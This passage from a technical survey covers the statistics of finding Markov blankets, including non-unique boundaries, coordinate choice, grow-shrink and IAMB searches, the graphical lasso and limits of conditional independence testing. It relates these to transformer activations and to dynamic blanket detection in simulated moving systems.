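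A blanket can be non-unique even without exact copies. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives an example in which A falls either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus a random error of at most 0.3. The target is near 10 if B is positive and near 0 if it is negative. Neither A nor B determines the other, but either one is enough to determine their shared sign, which is all that matters for the target. Peters proves that for continuous densities, the intersection property can fail only if the possible pairs (A, B) fall into separate regions that can be identified from either variable alone.

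Boege and Peters also show that one can recover the information A and B share. Boege takes the most informative variable that one can compute from A alone and also from B alone (in Peters's example, the sign). If the two premises hold, the target is independent of A and B given this variable. The same information then screens off the target whether one lists A or B, so the only ambiguity is which to list. For a neural network, this would be a reason to describe a boundary in terms of features rather than the units that carry them.

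*Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) reports that distributions with several boundaries are common in practical data. It introduces TIE*, a family of algorithms for finding all the boundaries, and compares it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 datasets. TIE* first finds one boundary, then deletes some of its members from the data and searches again. If the new set predicts the target equally well, TIE* keeps it and continues. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* points out that the guarantee of finding every boundary assumes a perfect test of whether two sets are equivalent.

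Extra boundaries can persist even in large samples. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, tested this with simulated gene-expression data that closely resembled real measurements. The number of equally predictive gene sets fell at first as they increased the sample size, but between 160 and 644 sets remained at sample sizes from 4,500 to 30,000. Some of these sets contained others and so were not boundaries, but at least 53 remained after they excluded the redundant ones. In a separate artificial example with 72 boundaries, the TIE* algorithm found all 72.

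They also warn that equally predictive sets can differ in which direct causes of the target they include. In their smallest example, {A, C} and {B, C} are both boundaries of a target, but A influences the target directly and B does not. An algorithm that returns only {B, C} would lead a biologist to the wrong gene, and someone studying a network could pick the wrong neuron in the same way.

One way to build a blanket for a group of variables is to combine a blanket for each member and then remove the group's own members. Liu and Liu (2018) prove that this works under a local version of the intersection property. It can fail for a group of two exact copies that both depend on some outside variable. Each copy is a blanket for the other, so removing the group's own members leaves the empty set. The empty set is not a blanket for the pair, because the pair still depends on the outside variable.

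Transformers produce many near-copies because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so whatever one layer writes usually remains readable in the next few. Word vectors can have interchangeable boundaries for similar reasons.

Near-copies do not strictly break the rule, but they make uniqueness mean little in practice. Suppose A, B and T are Gaussian, A correlates with T at 0.8, and B is a noisy copy of A that correlates with it at 0.999 and has no other connection to T. The only boundary of T is {A}. Replacing A with B leaves a leakage of 0.0018 nats, compared with the 0.51 nats that A and T share, and a test on a modest sample could easily fail to detect it.

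### Blankets depend on the coordinates

An earlier example showed that rotating two variables of a Gaussian chain destroys its blanket. Rotation can create dependence even where there was none at all. Let x and y be independent Gaussian variables with variances 4 and 1, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2, v = (x − y)/√2.

Both new variables have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Their correlation is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and their mutual information is 0.22 nats.

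A change of coordinates can also create a blanket. Every Gaussian distribution has a set of perpendicular axes along which its coordinates are independent, and principal component analysis finds them. In those coordinates, the Markov boundary of each variable is empty. Stretching and rotating the axes can then give the coordinates any non-degenerate covariance matrix, and hence any pattern of zeros in the precision matrix. So a linear transformation can turn any three Gaussian variables into the chain E – B – I, where B is a perfect blanket, as long as none of the three is an exact linear function of the others. Finding a blanket in Gaussian activity is therefore informative only if there was already a reason to use those coordinates.

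Goldfeld and colleagues note that mutual information stays the same under smooth, invertible changes to a whole vector, so rotating the inside, the blanket and the outside separately doesn't affect the leakage. Mixing variables across these groups can change it. The blanket formed by a full layer is therefore unaffected by rotating that layer, but the blankets that would be interesting, between groups of units within a layer, depend on the choice of axes.

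The residual stream is a particularly difficult place to look for Markov blankets. In the type of transformer that Qasim and colleagues analyse, every component reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. One can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust these matrices to compensate, without changing the model's outputs. (The stream also passes through a normalization step, but rotation preserves a vector's length, and one can absorb the learned scaling into the matrices.) However, the individual coordinates of the original and rotated models can have different Markov boundaries.

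In a 2023 study on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers found that individual coordinates of the stream have special significance in trained models, contrary to what the mathematics of the architecture would suggest. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension. If they are right, some of the structure along these coordinate axes reflects the training algorithm rather than what the model represents.

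### Noise, bins and limited predictors

Adding noise is the most direct way to deal with determinism. Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, which makes the information finite and sensitive to what the network has learned. In networks they trained to recognize handwritten digits, the number of errors was about 50 without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but it rose to 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5.

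Noise would also stop the single neuron from identifying all 10,000 prompts. If the neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cuts the information it carries from 9.2 to about 3.2 nats, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cuts it to about 5.5 nats. The leakage around this neuron therefore depends on the noise level the researcher chooses. Noise that can take any value also restores the intersection property in the models that Peters studies, though, as the near-copy showed, this may make little difference in practice.

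The noise has to enter the network while it runs, so that later layers compute with the noisy values. If a researcher adds it only to the recordings, the later layers will have used the clean values, and even a full layer will no longer be an exact blanket. Estimation can also require many samples. In the worst case, the number that Goldfeld and colleagues need grows exponentially with the size of the layer. One of their experiments needed 4 billion samples in theory, although in practice the estimates were stable with 4 million.

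Coarse-graining replaces exact activations with a few bins, so that tiny differences no longer identify a prompt. But the answer depends on the choice of bins, and binning a real blanket can stop it from fully separating inside from outside. For example, a blanket variable might have four equally likely values that both sides copy exactly. If a researcher merges these values into two pairs, inside and outside still share ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information given the merged variable.

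A more promising idea is to limit what the predictor can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which in Shannon's theory can carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans even though nobody without the key can use it. The paper therefore measures how much a variable improves predictions by members of a chosen family of predictors, V. With no limits on V, this usable information is mutual information, and under suitable restrictions it becomes R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

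Usable information has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies to neural representations. As a measure of leakage, it would be

usable leakage = H_V(inside | blanket) − H_V(inside | blanket, outside),

where H_V is the average of −ln p for the best predictor in the family, and p is the probability that it gives to the true value. The leakage is zero if the outside does not help the best available predictor. A linear predictor could do very little with the sixth decimal place of one neuron, so the one-neuron blanket would normally fail this test, as it should.

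Usable information depends on direction, so the outside may help to predict the inside when the reverse is not true, and a researcher would have to report two leakages. It also depends heavily on the family of predictors. If the family includes lookup tables, the one-neuron blanket is possible again. A sensible choice might be the functions that the network's own next layer can compute, because this would tie the boundary to information the network can use. The choice of coordinates still matters too. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that re-encoding an input can increase its usable information without adding new information, just as a model learns more easily from embeddings than from raw word sequences. Two exact copies are equally usable, so there would still be more than one boundary.

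### Choosing a basis

These measures don't determine which coordinates to use, but the architecture sometimes does. Each transformer layer contains an MLP block, which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations at that point would change what the network computes, so the neurons form a special set of coordinates, which researchers call a privileged basis.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the choice of basis makes a large practical difference. They looked for the smallest set of components that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form ("the parents are", not "is") when they replace everything outside the set with its average activity. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons inside the MLP than when they used the coordinates of its output, which has no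 privileged basis. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly, which is comparable to what sparse autoencoders achieve. These results identify components that matter under intervention and don't establish that the neurons have small Markov boundaries, but they make MLP neurons a more defensible starting point than the axes of the residual stream.

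Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main alternative where the architecture offers no preferred axes. Arora and colleagues list several weaknesses of SAEs that would each affect a search for blankets. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so information can bypass a blanket of dictionary entries through the reconstruction error. One feature may split into several narrower entries, which can then partly substitute for one another and make boundaries ambiguous. In feature absorption, a general entry is inactive when a more specific one is active, so the two become dependent because of how the SAE divides inputs between them.

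An SAE doesn't remove the determinism either. Arora and colleagues used dictionaries with eight times as many entries as the vectors have dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, all 32,768 entries are functions of the same 4,096 numbers, so a test for independence among them still needs noise or a limit on the predictor.

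## Testing for blankets with limited data

Adding noise or limiting the predictor can keep the network's determinism from making every blanket trivial, but a researcher must still work out from a finite sample which of the chosen variables form a blanket. A vector of 4,096 activations contains 8,386,560 pairs. If every pair were conditionally independent, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still produce about 419,000 false links.

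### A grow-and-shrink search

Many algorithms look for the boundary of one target variable in two phases. They start with an empty set and add variables until no outside variable seems to add information about the target, then remove any that turn out to be unnecessary. Averin and colleagues describe an early version, Grow-Shrink, which adds any variable that tests as dependent on the target given the current set. Its result can depend on the order in which it examines the variables. A later algorithm, the incremental association Markov blanket (IAMB), always adds the variable that has the most conditional mutual information with the target. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) explains that IAMB's inventors thought Grow-Shrink was slow to find the other parents of the target's children, which are often only weakly associated with the target.

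Consider a small Gaussian example. A and B are independent with variance 1. The target T is A + B plus noise of variance 1, and C is A + B plus separate noise of variance 0.5. The boundary of T is {A, B}, but C has the strongest correlation with T because it combines both. If IAMB knew all the information values exactly, its growing phase would go as follows (in nats):

| Current set | A would add | B would add | C would add | Leakage left |
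| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.381 | 0.549 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.024 | | 0.168 |
| C, A | | 0.144 | | 0.144 |
| C, A, B | | | | 0 |

In the shrinking phase, IAMB checks whether each member adds information once the others are known. C adds none given A and B, so IAMB removes it. It keeps both A and B because dropping either one from {A, B} would create a leakage of 0.347 nats.

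*Structure Learning of Markov Random Fields through Grow-Shrink Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimation* (2018) interprets the growing phase as greedily minimizing the last column. The phase is greedy because it evaluates only one added variable at a time. IAMB stops growing when the best candidate adds less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.03 nats, it would stop at {C} and leave a leakage of 0.168 nats. A and B would each add only 0.024 nats on their own, although together they would add seven times as much.

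### What the search assumes and costs

These algorithms usually assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the graph. Averin and colleagues give an example in which X raises Y, Y raises Z, and X also lowers Z directly by exactly as much as it raises Z through Y. X and Z are then independent, although X influences Z along two routes. Such cancellations may be more likely in neural networks than elsewhere, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together.

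As Boege points out, the proof that IAMB works relies on a related rule called composition. Under this rule, if the target is independent of A and independent of B given the current set, it is also independent of the pair. The rule fails if the target T records whether two fair coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it. IAMB would test each coin, find no dependence and return an empty blanket with a leakage of 0.69 nats.

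Faithfulness guarantees composition for exact independence. However, *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) shows that this guarantee fails once one tolerates small dependences, and that a stronger form of faithfulness is then necessary. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) instead tries to use an assumption weaker than faithfulness.

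The number of tests is manageable if boundaries are small. For a boundary with ten members among 4,096 variables, IAMB needs 11 rounds of about 4,090 comparisons each, or about 45,000 in total. Repeating this for every variable takes about 184 million comparisons. The 2021 survey reports that IAMB could handle synthetic networks with up to 1,000 nodes.

Large conditioning sets are a more serious problem. For discrete variables, the required sample grows exponentially with blanket size, according to *Learning LWF Chain Graphs* (2020). Twenty binary variables have 1,048,576 combinations of values, so a million samples would average less than one per combination. For continuous data, *Causal Structure Learning by Using Intersection of Markov Blankets* (2023) replaces IAMB's usual binning with an estimate based on each sample's nearest neighbours, but Averin and colleagues warn that such estimates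 become noisier as the conditioning set grows.

Conditioning on many variables is less of a problem for Gaussian data. With n samples and k conditioning variables, the standard error of a partial correlation is roughly 1/√(n − k − 3). If n is 5,000, conditioning on ten variables gives a standard error of 0.014, and conditioning on all 4,094 other variables in the layer raises it to 0.033. *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (2020) calls the second approach "total conditioning". It needs only one test per pair, whereas Grow-Shrink and IAMB run more tests with smaller conditioning sets. In simulations, *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) found that total conditioning, IAMB and two other algorithms were about equally accurate, but total conditioning became much slower as the number of variables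 increased.

### The graphical lasso

With Gaussian data one can also estimate all the links at once, since zeros in the precision matrix mark the pairs that are conditionally independent given everything else. Simply inverting the sample covariance matrix almost never produces exact zeros. Cavallo, Rey and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Precision Neural Networks*, add that the inverse doesn't even exist if there are fewer samples than variables. The graphical lasso instead finds the matrix Θ that minimizes

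tr(SΘ) − ln det Θ + λ Σ |Θ_jk|,

where S is the sample covariance matrix and the sum covers all off-diagonal entries. The first two terms measure how badly Θ fits the data. The third is a penalty on links, and increasing λ sets more of them to exactly zero. The estimated blanket of a group then consists of the outside variables that still have a nonzero entry with at least one member.

The graphical lasso's penalty also shrinks real links, which can create false ones. For example, in the Gaussian chain E – B – I, neighbours might correlate at 0.8 and the ends at 0.64. Even if the sample covariance S matches the true covariance exactly, a penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the estimated correlation between neighbours to 0.7. B then accounts for a correlation of only 0.7² = 0.49 between the ends, which is 0.15 below the value in S. Because this gap is larger than λ, the estimate includes a direct link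 between E and I, with a partial correlation of about 0.10 when the true value is zero. More data would not remove this link, since S is already exact, and any positive λ below 0.6 also produces a false link.

*Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables* (Wang and Allen, 2021) proposes a simple remedy of using a small λ and then deleting every entry below a second threshold. In the chain, the two real links have estimated partial correlations of 0.54, so a threshold that removes only the false link is easy to find. The paper proves that this method recovers the right links without the restrictive "incoherence" condition that the ordinary graphical lasso needs, although the real links must be stronger.

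Belilovsky, Kastner and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models*, list further requirements of the ordinary version. No variable may have too many links, because such "hubs" break the guarantees. The nonzero entries must not be too close to zero, and λ must be set correctly, although in practice nobody knows its best value.

The number of samples the graphical lasso needs grows as d² ln p, where p is the number of variables and d is the largest number of links any variable has. Doubling a layer from 4,096 to 8,192 units raises ln p only from 8.3 to 9.0, but doubling d quadruples the number of samples needed. A layer's width is therefore less of an obstacle than the density of its links. Superposition, which spreads each feature over many units, probably makes those links dense.

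Activations are rarely Gaussian, and the dependences between them may change with the input. For two-valued variables, the Ising model replaces the precision matrix. *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees* (Lin, Zhang and Michailidis, 2025) lets the strength of each link depend on outside information, which for a language model could be the type of text. With 4,096 units, this means learning almost 17 million functions instead of that many numbers.

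### No test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a useful test of conditional independence must assume something about the data's distribution. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution. Then its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5%, whatever the dependence and however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

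The proof hides X inside Z. It starts with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, rounds X to a finite number of binary digits, and writes those digits far down the binary expansion of Z. (A little extra noise keeps the distribution continuous.) The new Z is almost identical to the old one, but it contains the rounded X, so Y gives no further information about it. X and Y are therefore conditionally independent in the new distribution, though the samples look the same as before. A test that rejects independence at most 5% of the time in the new distribution will therefore reject it at most about 5% of the time in the original, where X and Y are dependent.

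*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two variables look strongly dependent to anyone who doesn't know to check that digit.

The theorem doesn't apply if Z takes only a few values, because one can then test for independence separately at each value. It also doesn't apply to ordinary independence, where shuffling the values of X shows what the data would look like if there were no dependence. Testing conditional independence this way would require shuffling X among samples with the same Z, but when Z is continuous, no two samples share a value of Z.

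### What practical tests can do

Shah and Peters respond by asking only for good predictions. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) uses one model to predict X from Z and another to predict Y from Z, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each sample. If R is this product, the test statistic is

√n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R).

If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the GCM statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, provided that the product of the two models' mean squared errors in estimating the conditional averages shrinks faster than 1/n. GCM can still miss a dependence that changes sign with Z. In an example from He and colleagues, the correlation between the two prediction errors is sin(Z), which averages to zero when Z is a standard normal variable, so GCM does not detect the dependence.

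He et al. attribute many of the false positives that occur in practice to prediction errors. If the models that predict X and Y from Z make related mistakes, their errors will correlate even when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. In two simulated settings, a popular test based on kernels (a way of comparing many nonlinear functions at once) had false-positive rates of 21% and 10%. More test data raises the false-positive rate if the models stay the same, because the test eventually detects their mistakes. A researcher with a billion recorded activations and a mediocre predictor could reject every true blanket.

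Averin and colleagues compare the main families of tests in their 2026 survey. In the table, n is the number of samples and k the number of conditioning variables:

| Family | Assumptions about the data | Cost of one test | With many conditioning variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial correlation | Gaussian | k³ | weak |
| Contingency table | discrete | n | weak |
| Kernel | very few | n³, or about n with approximations | moderate |
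| Nearest neighbour | very few | n log n per shuffle, many shuffles | weak |
| Machine learning | very few | slow | moderate, but little evidence |

None of the seven software libraries they examined has a built-in test from the last family, though research on such tests is active. *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (2026) describes a test that uses generative models and has theoretical guarantees even when the conditioning variable is a high-dimensional vector. As the sample grows, the test's false-positive rate approaches the chosen level, and it can detect dependences that shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

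Those guarantees are for large samples. With only 50 samples, the tests in *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) had moderate power to detect a real dependence in low dimensions. As the dimension increased, their power fell below the false-positive rate they were designed to allow. These tests compare distances between samples, and in high dimensions all the distances become similar.

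### Limits on measuring information

One could skip the yes-or-no test and estimate the leakage directly, but information is hard to measure too. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. If the bound is valid at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then at least 96% of the time it will be no higher than

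2 ln N + 5 nats.

For a million samples, this limit is about 33 nats. If two large groups of neurons shared 500 nats of information, no such method could certify more than a small part of that information, so none could show that a blanket accounts for most of the dependence.

As in the birthday paradox, N samples can all be different even if the variable has only on the order of N² possible values. It might also have vastly more, and the samples can't distinguish these cases. With N² values, its entropy would be only about 2 ln N, and a variable can't share more information than its own entropy. A valid lower bound on the shared information therefore can't exceed about 2 ln N when no value repeats.

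Confirming a blanket requires an upper bound on leakage, which assumption-free methods can't provide. For example, an encrypted message looks independent of the original to anyone without the key, even though it was computed from the original.

McAllester and Stratos suggest a more practical estimate, though it may be too high or too low. One trains a model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. To estimate usable leakage, both models predict the inside, the first from the blanket alone and the second from the blanket and the outside. Poor predictions from the first model raise the estimate, and poor predictions from the second lower it.

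### Small leaks add up

Even a test that works perfectly on each pair can miss a large leak. Suppose that, given the blanket, an internal variable has a correlation of 0.03 with each of 1,000 external variables, and that these are independent of one another. Each correlation explains 0.03² = 0.09% of the internal variable's remaining variance, so together they explain 90%. If the variables are Gaussian, the leakage is

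−½ ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.15 nats.

With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.032, slightly more than the correlation. A test at the 5% level would detect only about 16% of the links. With a correction for running 1,000 tests, finding even half of them would take about 18,000 samples. The graphical lasso with a typical penalty of about √(ln p / n), which is 0.083 here, would set all 1,000 links to zero even if the covariance matrix were estimated without error.

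Detecting a leak is much easier than locating it. Without leakage, the squares of the 1,000 sample correlations would add up to about 1, give or take 0.045. In this example they add up to about 1.9. A researcher should therefore test all the external variables together as well as testing each internal-external pair. Regressing the internal variable on all the external ones would not work with this sample, because 1,000 predictors can fit 1,000 samples perfectly even if the predictors are pure noise.

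The same problem affects any result that bounds only individual pairs, including Sakthivadivel's theorem on weak blankets. Even if every pair is within the bound, the total across thousands of pairs can be large.

### Hidden common causes

The discussion so far has assumed that the data include every relevant variable. If two recorded variables share an unrecorded cause, they can remain dependent no matter how many of the other recorded variables one conditions on.

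Wang and Allen write the effect on a Gaussian system as

recorded precision = Θ_O − Θ_OH Θ_H⁻¹ Θ_HO,

where O stands for the observed variables and H for the hidden ones. The first term contains the direct links among the observed variables. The second adds an apparent link between any two that connect to the same hidden variable.

For example, suppose one hidden variable with variance 1 drives p recorded neurons, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. Every pair of neurons then has a partial correlation of 1/p given all the others, even though no neurons are directly linked. This is 0.1 with ten neurons but 0.0044 with 227, because the hidden variable can be estimated almost exactly from the other neurons when there are many of them.

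Wang and Allen studied 227 neurons recorded in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched moving striped patterns. The recording covered 115,735 time points but left out most of the neurons in the region. The ordinary graphical lasso produced a very dense graph, which Wang and Allen attribute to the unobserved neurons. A method that models hidden variables explicitly produced a less dense graph, and their thresholding method produced a fairly sparse one.

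Since nobody knew the true connections, the researchers checked what proportion of links joined two neurons that preferred the same stripe direction, as such neurons are more likely to be functionally connected. The proportion was 18% for the graphical lasso, 29% for the hidden-variable method and 32% for thresholding. This is only modest support for thresholding, because neurons with the same preference also respond to the same stimulus, which is itself a common cause. The theory also assumes independent samples, but successive moments of a brain recording are not independent, and neither are successive words in a text.

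Whether to delete the weak links depends on what the analysis is for. In the example with one hidden variable, deleting them is correct if the aim is to recover the wiring. But the dependences are real, and each of the 227 neurons shares 0.34 nats of information with the rest. Deleting all the links would imply that each neuron has an empty blanket, which is false for the recorded variables.

A researcher can in principle record everything in an artificial network, but recording only one layer leaves out the earlier layers and the input, which affect many of that layer's units at once. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is another unrecorded variable. Averin and colleagues describe an algorithm, FCI, that allows for hidden causes, but in the worst case the computation it needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

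### Choosing a tolerance for leakage

Exact independence is unlikely and cannot be proved, so any claim to have found a blanket depends on how much leakage the researcher accepts. A significance level is a poor way to set this limit because the amount of leakage it tolerates shrinks as the sample grows. With a million samples, a partial correlation of 0.002 is significant at the 5% level, although it amounts to only 0.000002 nats. The same network's boundary would therefore seem to grow as the recording went on.

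A fixed tolerance in nats avoids this. It should apply to the joint leakage between the whole inside and the whole outside, because a limit on each pair of variables allows small leaks to accumulate. For a single Gaussian variable, a leakage of L nats means that the outside explains a fraction 1 − e^(−2L) of the variance that the blanket leaves unexplained. That is 2% for 0.01 nats and 18% for 0.1 nats. The acceptable tolerance depends on what the blanket is for, and the researcher should choose it before running the search.

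The leakage is also hard to interpret without knowing how much information inside and outside share when nothing is held fixed. In the Gaussian chain, conditioning on a noisy reading of B reduced the shared information from 0.26 nats to 0.033, which removed 87% of the dependence. If inside and outside had shared only 0.04 nats to begin with, the same leakage would mean that the blanket removed very little. Comparing the blanket with random sets of neurons of the same size also helps, because almost any large set will predict a good deal about the other neurons.

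Researchers should estimate the leakage on inputs they did not use in the search, and report its uncertainty and the smallest leakage they could have detected. With 1,000 samples and a 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.09, so a negative result is only weak evidence against weaker links. Repeating the search with several tolerances also helps. If the boundary gains or loses members at every step between 0.01 and 0.1 nats, its location depends mainly on the researcher's choice of tolerance.

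## Detection algorithms in simulated systems

Researchers can rarely tell from recorded data whether a search has found the right boundary, whatever tolerance they chose. Simulations make this easier to check because whoever wrote the simulation knows which parts belong together. Researchers have looked for blankets around simulated swinging balls, flames, cell-like clumps of particles and simple artificial agents. Most of these move, and it wasn't obvious that a Markov blanket could move with them.

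### Blankets around things that move

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) argues that a Markov blanket cannot mark the boundary of an agent whose path depends on what it senses. Demski, who works on AI alignment, credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. It assumes a model of the world with one variable for the physical state of each small region of space at each moment. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so the modeller has to draw it without knowing which way the grasshopper will go. A blanket around both possible paths also encloses empty air, while a blanket around only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper leaves it out once it hops. Every region has some blanket, but none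 encloses the grasshopper and nothing else.

Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops does not help find its boundary. Once the values of all the variables are known, none of them carries further information about the others, so every set is trivially a blanket. Adding a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes does not help either, because the modeller must already have located the grasshopper to define that variable.

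John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent when conditioned on it, even if it depends on many regions at once and is not a cut through a graph. One such variable is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, which has a value whichever way the grasshopper hops.

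The Gaussian chain E – B – I illustrates the difference between a blanket that moves with an object and one fixed in place. I is the temperature inside a grasshopper, B is the temperature of its skin, and E is the temperature of the air beside it. The leakage, which is the information E and I share given B, is zero wherever the grasshopper lands. If B is instead the reading of a thermometer fixed at the left landing place, the leakage is zero only when the grasshopper hops left. When it hops right, the thermometer measures unrelated air, and E and I share their full 0.26 nats. If the grasshopper hops left half the time, the average leakage is 0.13 nats, even when the direction of each hop is known.

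Demski accepted Wentworth's reply and marked his post "no longer endorsed", but part of the difficulty remains. Wentworth agreed that the simplest setup lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski pointed out that a blanket made from arbitrary functions no longer comes with a causal graph, so it may not have anything like inputs and outputs. A linear change of variables can also give almost any three Gaussian variables a perfect blanket, so anyone who searches over functions needs a further reason to prefer one blanket to another.

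Biehl, Ikegami and Polani argue in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* that any way of representing agents must allow for movement, for metabolism, which replaces an agent's matter, and for the possibility that events turn out differently.

The subject of a sentence can appear at a different token position in every text, so whatever a language model computes about it appears in a different vector each time. A fixed list of activations would miss it, much as a thermometer fixed in one place stops measuring a grasshopper that hops away.

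### Leakage inward and outward

Ordinary leakage is symmetric, so it cannot show whether the outside is affecting the inside or the reverse. Andrew Critch proposes two directed measures in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where he defines the boundary of a living system as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". He divides the world into four parts that closely match the particular partition. With the same letters as before (i, s, a and e) and a prime for the value one time step later, the measures are:

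infiltration = I(i′, a′ ; e | i, a, s)

exfiltration = I(s′, e′ ; i | a, s, e)

I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information. Infiltration is the information the outside carries about the system's next internal and active states, beyond what the system's own present state provides. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, from inside to outside. Both are summarized over time by their average or maximum. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives an airborne virus as an example of an inward leak and mind reading as an example of an outward one.

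Suppose an external variable adds 0.1 times its value to an internal variable at every step. If the noise has variance 1, and the external variable also has variance 1 given the system's state, infiltration is ½ ln 1.01, or about 0.005 nats per step. Exfiltration can be zero at the same time.

Infiltration and exfiltration give different results from ordinary leakage on the two chains from the discussion of Friston's formalism. In a discrete-time version of the one-way chain, both measures are exactly zero, although the two ends are slightly dependent given the middle variable's present value. In the symmetric chain, both ends influence the middle variable. If we count that variable as sensory, the influence from inside is exfiltration, and if we count it as active, the influence from outside is infiltration. The measures therefore agree with path blankets rather than with blankets at a single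 moment.

The result also depends on which histories are averaged over. A pattern that drifts through an empty simulated world has almost no infiltration under many divisions, because there is hardly anything outside to leak in. Its boundary becomes informative only if the histories include obstacles, food or other patterns. Critch defines his measures but doesn't compute them for any system, and he takes as given the division into four parts that a boundary detection algorithm has to find.

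### How dynamic Markov blanket detection works

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm that tries to do this for moving things. They accept that blankets are far too common to define objects, since every element of a system has one at every moment, and allowing blankets to move adds many more. Their further principle is simplicity. Among all the ways of dividing a system, they look for one that gives a compact, low-dimensional description of how the whole system behaves. (*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft with no experiments, would instead look for boundaries at the scale where causes determine effects most tightly.)

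Checking every possible blanket would take too long, so Beck and Ramstead start from the answer they want and fit it to the data. They assume that a few hidden macroscopic variables drive everything the researcher can observe. For a single object, one group of hidden variables summarizes the environment, another the boundary and a third the inside of the object. At each time step, the new values are a linear function of the old ones plus noise, with two influences missing:

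| | Environment now | Boundary now | Object now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Environment next** | allowed | allowed | 0 |
| **Boundary next** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Object next** | 0 | allowed | allowed |

Each observed element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, has a label that marks it as part of the environment, the boundary or the object. The label determines which group of hidden variables drives the element's measurements. Labels can change from one step to the next, but the table's two zeros apply to them as well, so an element must spend time in the boundary when it moves between the environment and the object. A point on a fuse, for instance, starts as environment, joins the boundary as the flame arrives, becomes part of the object while it burns, and then leaves through the boundary.

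In the model, each label can have several "roles", each with its own linear relation between the hidden variables and the measurements. A single linear relation per label would be too rigid, because burned and unburned fuse both belong to the environment but have very different measurements.

The algorithm then has to infer the labels, the hidden variables and the model's parameters, which depend on one another. It uses variational Bayesian expectation maximization, which approximates their joint distribution by treating the three as independent and updating each in turn. It uses its current estimate of the hidden variables to compute the probability of each label for every element at every time. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the paths of the hidden variables, adjusts the parameters, and repeats. Each round is meant to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the data.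 The bound is higher when the model fits closely and lower when it is unnecessarily complex, so maximizing it tends to switch off hidden dimensions and roles that don't help explain the data.

The procedure can get stuck in a poor solution. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each simulation, with 50 passes through the data per run, and kept the run with the highest bound.

The algorithm builds the zeros into its model from the start and never tests whether the inside and outside are independent in the data. Every run therefore returns a division with a blanket, even if the real system has none. The blanket consists of inferred hidden variables rather than the measurements labelled as boundary. Conditioning on those measurements could still leave considerable leakage, and Beck and Ramstead report no estimate of it. In Bruineberg and colleagues' terms, the algorithm finds a Pearl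 blanket in a fitted model.

### Results in four simulations

Newton's cradle is the smallest of the four systems with several parts. It is a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with zero to three balls displaced at the start. An earlier static method, based on the forces between the balls, returned one object centred on the middle ball no matter how many balls were moving.

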